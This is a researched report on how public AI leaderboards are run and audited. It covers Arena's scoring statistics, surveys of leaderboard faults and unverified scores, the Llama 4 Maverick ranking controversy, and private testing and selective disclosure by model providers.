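# Audits of how public AI leaderboards are run: undisclosed practices, opacity and conflicts of interest

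## How public AI rankings are made, and what an outside audit can see

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks artificial intelligence models, most often the large language models behind chatbots, by their scores on a common measure. Companies consult leaderboards when choosing a model to buy, and investors and researchers use them to judge who is ahead. The operator is the organisation that runs the table and sets its rules, and the providers are the companies and laboratories whose models appear in it. The scores also depend on people who write test questions or vote on answers. Readers mostly take the result on trust, since few could repeat the measurement.

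Outside auditors try to establish how a leaderboard's operator arrived at its ranking: which models could enter, which results counted, which ones the operator published and who paid. How much they can learn depends a good deal on the kind of leaderboard.

### Four kinds of leaderboard

The simplest kind of ranking uses a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun a model and verify its score. The best-known example was the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models on it from 2023 onwards and has since archived the project. The headline score was the plain average of a model's accuracy on six benchmarks, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM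 Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). The drawback is that public questions end up in training data, and a model may then do well from memory.

Arena began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It has no fixed set of questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users; in June 2026 Arena put the total at more than 82 million. New prompts arrive daily, so a provider has no answer key to memorise. But an outsider cannot rerun the test, because each vote happened once, between two particular answers.

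Other operators write their own questions and keep them secret. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs its SEAL leaderboards on unpublished prompts with expert graders. The research group Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, unpublished. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to train or tune a model on the test. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the marking, which matters more when the operator does business with the firms it ranks.

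A composite index merges several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The operator chooses the weights. Each category counts for 25%, but the weights within a category differ. AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, makes up 15% of the index, while GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, makes up 5%. The operator also runs the models through the tests itself, under common settings. One of the nine tests uses 657 tasks that outsiders cannot see, so an auditor can recheck only some parts of the index.

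### From votes to scores

On a fixed test the score is simply the share of right answers. Votes need more work, because a model that has mostly met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor i a positive strength s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose users compared three models, preferring A to B in 200 of 300 battles and B to C in 200 of 300, while A and C never met. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The statistical model then predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of battles. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would work equally well. Real votes never fit exactly, so the operator computes the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes the logarithm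 of strength on a chess-style scale where 400 points represent a tenfold difference in strength, so A, with twice the strength of B, would lead it by about 120 points.

That 80% figure is an inference that holds only under certain assumptions, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the main audit of Arena so far.

Sampling has to be unbiased, meaning that the results used in the calculation fairly represent how each model performs. If A's provider had entered ten near-identical versions and published only the one with the luckiest results, A's estimated strength would be too high. Conditions must also stay constant. If A and B had met in a year when most prompts were casual English chat, and B and C in a year when many were programming tasks, comparing A with C through B would mix results from two different kinds of contest. Finally, a chain of battles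 has to connect every model with every other. Without B, there would be no evidence for comparing A with C. Even when every model is connected, the calculation can fail if one group of models wins every battle against the rest. If C had lost all 300 of its battles, for example, the best-fitting value for its strength would shrink towards zero without settling.

Operators can correct for some departures from these assumptions. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair of models, so that frequent pairs do not dominate the fit. Arena maintains in its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that its scores therefore stay unbiased however it sets the sampling. That seems right about the frequency of pairs, but reweighting cannot supply new votes for a model that left before the prompts changed, and it does not address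 scores that a provider withheld from the public.

### How much error a score carries

Any score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on chance. The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the score that unlimited votes would produce. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

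If a model wins 550 of 1,000 battles against a single opponent, its win rate is 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 51.9% to 58.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which works better for win rates near 0 or 100% but gives the same figures here. On Arena's scale, a 55% win rate is a 35-point lead, which could plausibly be as small as 13 points or as large as 57. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score, and usually collects more.

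Arena turns these intervals into a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Readers often treat two models with overlapping intervals as tied, which is a cautious rule. If two scores each have an independent standard error of 10 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 39 points, but a direct test of the difference would detect a gap of 28.

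Fixed tests have the same problem, with questions instead of votes. The first Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks, including GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions from many subjects. A model that gets 60% right has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MMLU. Yang and Chen point out that GSM8K therefore contributed far more noise to the average than MMLU, since the leaderboard weighted them equally.

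A confidence interval covers only this kind of luck. Calculating one involves assuming that somebody picked the model before seeing its score, that the operator didn't selectively discard votes, and that the test was a sensible one. The interval can be narrow even when these assumptions are false.

### Decisions behind the table

An operator has to settle a number of matters that move the ranking and that readers of the table usually cannot see:

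- Which models may enter, and in which version. Arena lists only models open to the public, or ones whose provider commits to opening them within two weeks of the score's release.
- Whether providers may test unreleased models in private. Arena permits this under code names and shares the results with the provider alone.
- How often each model appears in battles. The chance is "typically uniform" for public models under Arena's policy, with adjustments for the sake of "leaderboard integrity and user experience".
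- When a model leaves, and whether anyone announces it.
- Who receives the prompts and votes. Providers that test unreleased models on Arena get conversation data from those tests.
- Which tests or votes count, and by what formula. In an entry of 12 May 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats, and added corrections for two biases that it had found in them.
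- Who pays. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and model laboratories, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena has put more of its policy in writing than most operators have, which is one reason it supplies so many of the examples. Readers can learn the rules from a written policy, but not how often the operator used the discretion those rules allow. They also can't assume that the operator follows the rules. Singh and colleagues found that Arena's sampling and removals in early 2025 often did not match its written policy.

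### What an auditor can work with

The most obvious material for an audit is the operator's own data and source code. In its 2026 policy, Arena states that it releases "a fraction" of what it collects, then claims that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Under its earlier name, LMArena, the company published the software that computes its rankings, with an example that downloads a public set of votes and produces ratings and 95% intervals in a few lines of code. An auditor can use these to check the arithmetic and see how the order changes under other assumptions. But the software starts from a finished table of battles, after earlier steps have decided what goes into it. One such step is the filter Arena introduced in September 2025 to drop votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Singh and colleagues also established that the released datasets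 contain no private battles, so refitting the public votes could not have exposed private testing.

Old copies of a leaderboard can show when it changed. Singh and colleagues used the change log of Arena's leaderboard files on Hugging Face to assemble about 14,300 records of ratings, licences and battle counts from January 2024 to April 2025. An auditor can use such a log to find when a model was added and when its battle count stopped rising, whether or not the operator announced its retirement, but the log does not include the reason for the change. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still offers downloads of both the results and the submission requests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a fuller record than most operators leave.

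An auditor has to watch the site itself to find models that never reached the public table. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues used an automated program to collect about 5,800 battles from Arena, and found models under code names that did not appear in the rankings. They asked each of these models who had made it and accepted the answer if it stayed the same over several prompts. A model can be wrong about its origin, and the auditors concede that some attributions may be mistaken. The method yields a count of private variants for that period, but not their scores.

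An auditor can observe the operator's conduct more closely by submitting its own models. Most of the audit team worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on Arena. The team entered two identical copies of one model under separate code names, so any gap between their scores had to be due to chance. As a provider, Cohere also received the prompts that Arena sent to its models, which outsiders without a model cannot see. The team could use these to measure how often users repeated a question from one month to the next. But an auditor with its own models competes in the ranking it is auditing. This does not make its numbers wrong, but it gives readers a reason to prefer findings that others can reproduce from public data. Funding from the operator can also complicate an auditor's independence. In April 2026, Arena described a programme that funds academic research on AI evaluation.

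Outsiders can test whether the gap between two models' published scores is statistically significant if the operator releases the scores and the results on individual questions. Yang and Chen tested 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the gap was no larger than chance would explain, even before any allowance for hidden testing. This is strong evidence that a single step in rank means little. It doesn't show that any provider hid anything, because public data don't reveal how many versions a provider discarded or how closely they resembled the published one. When the test set is private, outsiders can't run even this test unless the operator releases results for each question.

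None of these methods reveals the scores of private variants or the contracts between operators and providers. Singh and colleagues could count other providers' hidden models but never saw their scores, so they estimated the benefit of choosing the best one through simulation and a small experiment of their own. Bansal and Maini could show from Scale AI's own website that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI, which also ranked their models. An outsider can learn what those customers paid, and whether any agreement covered the evaluations, only if one of the parties discloses it.

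## Surveys of many leaderboards: missing documentation and unverified scores

Most audits examine a single leaderboard. To find out what is normal, researchers have to survey many leaderboards in less depth, relying mostly on what the operators have written down. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) at Queen's University in Canada made the first broad attempt in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*.

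### How 1,045 leaderboards get their scores

The team searched Hugging Face and GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the word "leaderboard". It also downloaded the archive of Papers With Code, a site that gathered results from machine-learning papers. It kept the leaderboards that ranked models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and removed duplicates and boards that no longer worked. This left 1,045 leaderboards, 566 of them on Papers With Code.

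The researchers then read each operator's documentation, papers and revision history. They opened 1,485 discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face to ask about anything unclear, and got replies to 685. They sorted the leaderboards into five patterns of work. As a check, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 leaderboards and disagreed on only two.

- **External evaluation integration (61.6%).** The operator collects scores that somebody else has already produced, from papers or from submissions.
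- **Pointwise model evaluation (41.1%).** The operator runs each model on a set of questions and has the answers marked.
- **Model output evaluation (9.1%).** The provider runs the model and sends in its answers for the operator to mark.
- **Pairwise model evaluation (2.6%).** Judges compare two models' answers, as on Arena.
- **Direct model evaluation (0.4%).** Judges rate the model as a whole, for example on how openly its maker released it.

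The shares add up to more than 100% because 150 leaderboards use several patterns.

By this count, the most common kind of leaderboard operator publishes outside scores without measuring any itself. That result comes almost entirely from Papers With Code, which kept a separate small table for each task; 564 of its 566 tables worked this way. Of the other 479 leaderboards, only 80 (one in six) accepted outside scores, and about 89% ran the models themselves. The overall result is accurate for the sample but doesn't represent the leaderboards that most people consult well.

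When an operator accepts outside scores, the ranking is only as reliable as the submissions. Papers With Code lets any registered user add, change or delete a result without approval. MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, asks for the model's answers along with the score so that the operator can re-score them. A provider could still run the test several times and submit the best attempt. Zhao and colleagues see a similar risk wherever providers produce the answers themselves, and suggest that operators rerun a sample.

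Excluding Papers With Code also changes the figures on documentation. Only 35% of all the leaderboards had a GitHub repository, which the researchers call a significant gap in transparency, but outside Papers With Code the share was 76%. Links to a paper, codebase or website about the ranked models were less common outside Papers With Code, which always supplied them. The 195 leaderboards that offered no such links were 19% of the total, but 41% of those outside Papers With Code. Without a link, a reader may struggle to work out exactly which model the operator tested.

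### Eight recurring faults

In programming, a "smell" is a sign that software may have an underlying problem. Zhao and colleagues define a leaderboard smell as a recurring operational problem that makes a leaderboard less reliable, available, maintainable or usable, so a brief outage does not count. The table below also separates failures of disclosure from failures of upkeep, which Zhao and colleagues do not do, because the difference matters for trust in a ranking.

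| Smell | What is wrong | Example | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing | The operator defines something too vaguely | The Coding LLMs Leaderboard left it unclear how it arrived at its scores | Disclosure |
| Missing | Something that readers would expect is absent | M3DBench gave no evaluation or training settings | Mostly disclosure |
| Mismatched | The description differs from the facts | LLM-Leaderboard presented 10-shot scores as 0-shot | Disclosure |
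| Inaccessible | Something that should be online stays unavailable | Users of the MTEB leaderboard could not download one of its datasets for about three months | Upkeep, though it blocks checking |
| Deprecated | An obsolete item stays on the board | CanAiCode still carried a retired test called "junior-dev" | Upkeep |
| Misdisplayed | An item appears wrongly or in the wrong format | Q-Bench had a misaligned table for over four months | Upkeep |
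| Redundant | The same item appears twice, or nobody uses it | KoLA listed two models under one name | Upkeep |
| Unresponsive | A page loads but does not react to users | KoLA's submission portal did not respond | Upkeep |

The mismatch is the most serious of these for a ranking. In a 0-shot test the model sees only the question, while in a 10-shot test it first sees ten worked examples, which often helps. A reader who compared LLM-Leaderboard's figures with true 0-shot scores from elsewhere would have been comparing results from two different tests.

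Maintenance faults can also mislead readers. On the LLM Safety Leaderboard, two well-known models from Anthropic and OpenAI disappeared when a user applied a filter and did not return when the user removed it. This looks like just a bug, but anyone reading the table then would have seen an incomplete ranking. The "missing" type is also mixed, since it includes both broken links and settings that nobody ever published.

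The researchers count 476 cases, of which 438 fit the eight types; the others were ordinary faults such as typing errors. By the end of the study, 207 cases had a fix, sometimes written by the researchers. Operators had acknowledged another 65 that remained open, and other users had confirmed three more. The remaining 201 cases (42%) rest on the researchers' judgement alone. No operator had refuted any case, but many had not answered, and the researchers concede that some reports may be false alarms.

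It is also hard to tell how common each fault is, because the paper ranks the smells by how many parts of a leaderboard they affect rather than by number of cases. The confusing type ranks first, affecting eight of the nine parts. One leaderboard can supply several cases, as Stanford's HELM Classic did, so the 476 cases do not represent 476 faulty leaderboards. As a remedy, the researchers propose a "Leaderboard Bill of Materials", a machine-readable inventory of each step in producing a ranking, including the versions of the models and tests.

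### No verified scores on Hugging Face

Hugging Face ran the models itself for its old Open LLM Leaderboard, but the boards it introduced in February 2026 rely on scores that others submit. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) described these submissions as "transparent, versioned, and reproducible". Hugging Face's announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), was more specific about reproducibility, saying that "verified badges prove that the results can be reproduced."

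A model's page on Hugging Face stores its scores in a small text file, and the benchmark's page gathers them into a table. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation, the file must name the benchmark and task and give a score. The date, source, method notes and verification token are optional. A score counts as verified only if it has a valid token, which is cryptographic proof that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing program.

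On Hugging Face, anyone may propose a score for any model, but the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their board. Providers therefore have some control over which outside scores readers see.

On 22 October 2026 VIDRAFT, a South Korean AI company, counted how many scores on Hugging Face's official benchmarks were verified, and published the result on the developer site DEV. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that 44 of the 49 benchmarks had entries, with 1,108 entries from 102 organisations, and that none of them was verified, including the 44 in first place.

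VIDRAFT had a conflict of interest, because its own models, listed under the name FINAL-Bench, led 11 of the 44 boards. On its website VIDRAFT (2026) calls the count a self-audit, "not third-party verification", and lists press coverage of it among the company's achievements. By early December it was advertising 16 first places. The conflict casts little doubt on the count, because anyone can retrieve the same entries from Hugging Face without an account. It matters more for the company's choice to also check whether the leading entries had notes on how the score was obtained. All 11 of its own did, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations.

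Four of the company's 11 leads were smaller than half a point. On MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions from many academic subjects, its model scored 88.12% and the nearest rival scored 88.00%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.42, so a lead of 0.12 could easily be luck.

VIDRAFT got a perfect score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, by having its model answer each problem 16 times and counting only the most frequent answer. The model's average accuracy over single attempts was 98.75%. The best rival scored 97.70%, and if that figure was also an average over single attempts, VIDRAFT's lead on the same measure is about one point, not 2.3. Readers can spot this kind of problem if an entry includes a note on its method, but 16 of the 44 leading entries had none.

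An unverified score may still be accurate. A provider that tests its model carefully on its own computers gets no badge, and when nobody has a badge, the lack of one doesn't distinguish careful submitters from careless ones. More likely, the scheme had not caught on. Months after the launch, Hugging Face was still describing verified scores as something it was "building toward". Even a badge would show only how one evaluation ran, because the file has no field for how many other runs the submitter made and discarded.

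### Who writes the influential tests

Operators also depend on the people who write the tests, and a few institutions may have a large influence on many leaderboards at once. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) tried to measure this influence in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They took their benchmarks from Evidently AI's public registry, which listed 248 in June 2025, and compared them with a Stanford list of 418 AI models.

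Their measure of a benchmark's influence combines citations in research papers with stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. A benchmark b with c_b citations and s_b stars has the weight

a_b = log(1 + c_b) + 0.25 × log(1 + s_b).

The institutions behind the benchmark share this weight equally, and an institution's authority is the sum of its shares. With base-10 logarithms, a benchmark with 999 citations and 9,999 stars has a weight of 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, so two institutions that wrote it together would get 2 each. Ten times as many citations would add only about 1 to the weight, so a single famous benchmark cannot dominate the total.

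Even so, authority was very unequally distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 on a scale where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one holder has nearly everything. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. Model-making had meanwhile spread to many more organisations. In 2023, 95 organisations released their first model, whereas no year before 2021 had more than two newcomers.

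The exact Gini figure deserves some caution. If a hundred institutions write one test together, each receives a hundredth of its weight, so a few large collaborations can create a long tail of institutions with almost no authority. The data on institutions are also rough, because the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to supply each author's affiliation from the paper's title and year, and did not merge different spellings of the same name. The study covers only benchmarks whose data and code are public, so it leaves out private tests, where an owner's control over access is strongest.

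Citations measure attention rather than control over leaderboards. A university that created a widely used test does not decide which models appear on another organization's leaderboard or which scores a provider submits. Cebrian and colleagues consider the concentration partly useful because shared tests make results comparable, but they warn that a field can get stuck with its early choices. In their simulation, introducing new benchmarks faster reduced the concentration, while stronger penalties for tuning models to the tests had little effect.

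### Missing records and actual advantage

A survey can show that a record is missing, but not whether anyone gained from its absence. For example, someone would have to rerun all the models under both settings to learn whether LLM-Leaderboard's mislabelled scores moved any model up the table. The leaderboard would look the same whether the operator favoured a provider or copied the wrong label by accident.

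Surveys also miss practices that leave no public trace. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly from documents and revision histories, so they say their count of problems may be a lower bound. None of their eight types of problem covers private testing or withheld scores, and a leaderboard with complete documentation could allow both. To detect any advantage a provider gained from these practices, an auditor has to compare, model by model, what the provider tested with what it released.

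## Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, April 2025: the ranked model was not the released one

In April 2025, users of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, made this comparison themselves. Meta had advertised the model with a second-place score on Arena, but a different version had earned that score.

### Second place at launch

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025. Anyone could download the two finished models, the smaller Scout and the mid-size Maverick, while a third, Behemoth, was still in training. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick entered Arena in second place with 1,417 points, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was a remarkable rank for an open-weight model, and Meta included the score in its launch announcement.

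Meta disclosed that the score came from a special version. The announcement credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, attributed the 1,417 points to "an experimental chat version". Small print elsewhere in Meta's materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta never told readers that the results did not apply to the freely available model. Even a reader who noticed these descriptions could have expected to be able to download the ranked version.

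The sentence about cost was also misleading because it combined the price of running one model with the score of another. The experimental version wrote longer answers, and since hosting companies charge by the amount of text a model produces, each answer would have cost more. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of Meta's documents, classes the 1,417 points as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in the model card, the technical description Meta published with the models.

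### How users noticed

People who tried Maverick through other services found that it behaved quite differently from the Arena model, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, traced the difference to the sentence in Meta's announcement. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and the released model "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. Lambert also called the Arena results "fake", which goes a bit far, since users had preferred the experimental version's answers in real battles. But nobody outside Meta could download that version.

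Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the model's second place had impressed him and that he had missed the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that earned it.

By 8 April Arena had responded with a public statement, the core of which Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for inspection and promised to add the public version of Maverick and update its policies. It said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have stated more plainly that it had tuned the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. TechCrunch described the statement as an apology, according to FeedBagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. Willison called it a "pseudo-apology",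 which seems more accurate because the quoted passages criticise Meta's conduct but not Arena's.

### What the battles showed

The released battles included the prompts, both models' answers and the users' votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi had trouble finding an answer that did not open by praising the user's question. Beebom's reviewer, in *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, was baffled that users repeatedly chose verbose and often incorrect answers. This was one journalist's impression, and the errors were not counted, but anyone could check it against the released battles. The battles did not include the released Maverick, which Arena had yet to add, so readers could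 not compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts.

Arena already had a tool for estimating how much presentation contributes to a score. Its "style control" adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log(odds that i beats j) = log s_i − log s_j + γ × d_ij

Here d_ij is the difference between the two answers in length and formatting, and γ is the strength of voters' preference for longer or more formatted answers. The operator estimates γ from the votes. Suppose voters pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time, and one of two equally good models always writes the longer answer. The ordinary calculation would give that model a lead of about 42 points. Style control would attribute the lead to length and rate the models as equal.

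With this correction, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, and its score dropped 110 points to 1,307. The drop does not directly measure the effect of style, because the correction also changes other models' scores. The model must have had other advantages to still rank fifth. Some of these may have been real quality, but the correction covers only length and formatting, so a habit of praising users could still have won votes.

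### The released version's rank

By 12 April 2025, Arena had ranked the standard Maverick 32nd, according to The Decoder. It was below GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of which were many months old.

The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally, so the fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in score. It also notes that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer and widely used model. Arena's ranking was therefore a doubtful guide to general ability even for models not specially tuned for it.

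The released model did better in other tests. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its index at the time, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the open-weight DeepSeek V3, which led the models shown with 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its worst results were on long documents. In a test by the fiction site Fiction.live, on stories of about 120,000 tokens (word fragments), Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. The released Maverick was a decent model with a serious weakness, but none of these results would have ranked it second in the world.

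### Meta's explanations and a separate accusation

Meta did not dispute that the two versions differed. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena model as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena", as if the high score were a side effect.

In a passage Willison quotes from a 29 April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a Maverick that could rank near the top of Arena. He said the released version ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all". He argued that Arena is a poor target for product development, which may well be true, but Meta had promoted the launch with the tuned version's score three weeks earlier.

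People often confuse this with a second accusation made at the same time. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes an online post whose writer claimed to have asked to resign over Llama 4. According to the post, company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the later stages of training so that the results would look acceptable. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He said the uneven quality users reported came from outside services that had not yet set up the models properly.

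Training on test questions could not explain the Arena score, because Arena has no fixed set of questions. It could only have inflated results on other benchmarks, and the post contained no evidence that outsiders could check. Some of the poor early results were due to how answers were scored. When Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43. Maverick's rose by only one point, to 50, so the correction did little to settle the argument about the larger model.

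The accusation resurfaced when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found a company. Melissa Heikkilä interviewed him for the Financial Times in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, which Ars Technica republished in January 2026. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and explained that the team had picked different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

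LeCun's remark is important because he was a senior insider, though he was leaving Meta. It confirms that Meta used different models for different tests. The quoted words do not name the benchmarks or mention training on test questions, so they neither support the online post nor contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

Some later accounts have overstated the evidence. Meta mentioned the experimental version on the day of the launch, and Arena is the only leaderboard where its use is documented, but Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta "later admitted" to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites LeCun's interview and refers to "admitted manipulation of benchmark results". That fairly describes LeCun's view, but Meta as a company had admitted only to submitting a customised model.

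### Arena's part

Much of the press coverage was about Meta. But Arena chose to list the experimental version on its public leaderboard, even though that version appears to have been ineligible under Arena's own rules.

LMSYS (2024), the research group then running Arena, updated the site's policy on 31 May 2024. That version allowed private testing but limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. A model qualified if its weights were open, or if it was available through a public API or as a service such as Google's Bard. The Verge reported that Meta's conduct "isn't explicitly against LMArena's rules", and heise online noted that Arena did not forbid testing customised models. Both are right about testing, but the policy had a separate rule for the leaderboard.

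The experimental Maverick's weights were not open, and Willison's complaint suggests that it was not available as a service either. A few weeks later, Arena replied to outside critics, insisting that its policy had always been to publish results only for models open to the public. On a plain reading of that policy, Arena should not have listed the experimental Maverick.

The most likely explanation is another clause of the 2024 policy. If a provider released a model while Arena was still testing it, Arena would "immediately switch" to its procedure for public models. The clause was written as if the released model would be the one Arena had been testing, and the listed steps did not include checking this. When Meta released a model named Llama 4 Maverick, Arena apparently treated the model it had been testing as public.

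How much Arena knew beforehand is harder to establish. It must have known that the anonymous model came from Meta, because it shared private results with providers. At the time, Arena announced the score of a model tested before release once it had collected 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. It had therefore probably gathered most of the votes behind the launch-day score before the public had seen any version of Maverick. Arena's staff could have read the model's long, emoji-filled answers at any point, but they could not have compared them with the released model before 5 April, and only Meta knew which version it would publish. Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised implies that the staff had not understood this, but no public document confirms or refutes it.

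Arena may also have found it difficult to pay close attention to each model. By April 2025 it had run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models, according to LMArena (2025), and Meta alone had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4.

The leaderboard's only warning was the model's name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was accurate but did not make clear that the downloadable Maverick was a different model. The word "experimental" was a weak clue, since Google was then also using it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could try. Arena could have prevented most of the confusion by noting beside the score, as soon as Meta's download appeared, that the ranked version was unavailable.

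LMArena revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and the mid-2025 version required a listed model to be "generally available to the public". A public API now needed transparent pricing and documentation, and a service had to be widely accessible, so a provider could no longer qualify by opening a model to a handful of users. This requirement hardly changed for open-weight models like Maverick, because the 2024 rule had already required their weights to be open. The revised policy also explicitly allowed providers to test several variants before release. The new listing criteria still did not commit Arena to checking that the model it had tested was the one the provider released.

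## Private testing and selective disclosure on Arena

At the end of April 2025, about three weeks after Llama 4 Maverick's launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* made the wider charge that a few large companies could test many unreleased models on Arena at once, release whichever scored best and keep the other scores secret. Singh and colleagues argued that this inflated those companies' scores. Arena rejected most of the paper, and the two sides' estimates of the benefit differed almost tenfold.

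### How the audit began

The study began with a concern at Cohere, which put its open-weight model Aya Expanse on Arena in October 2024 and thought it appeared in too few battles compared with proprietary models. In November, Cohere's researchers asked Arena why. Singh and colleagues write that they learned during those conversations that some providers were privately testing several variants at a time. Arena published an account of its benchmarking policy in December, and the researchers believe their questions helped prompt it. They kept noticing models under code names and began collecting data in January 2025.

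Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. A ninth was at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory whose models also compete on Arena, and the other four were at universities. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions and the complaint. Cohere's interest still matters, because a rule that restricted Meta and Google would have helped it. But an auditor with no models on Arena would have had no reason to ask about sampling, and might never have heard about the private tests.

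The audit covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Press reports repeated these totals, but the totals have little bearing on private testing because Arena removes private battles from the data it releases. The count of hidden models comes from 5,864 battles that the team's own program collected from January to March 2025, at roughly 150 a day. It also draws on about 500 battles from Arena's separate vision leaderboard, which covers models that can interpret images.

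### Counting the hidden models

The program began each battle by asking both models who they were, sometimes telling them to give only their name and who had trained them. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this question also kept the audit from affecting the ranking. As a further precaution, the program then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

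| Provider | Private models on the main leaderboard | Further private models on the vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

The audit included Cohere's four models on the main leaderboard. The program got no usable answer from another 14 models, so their makers remain unknown.

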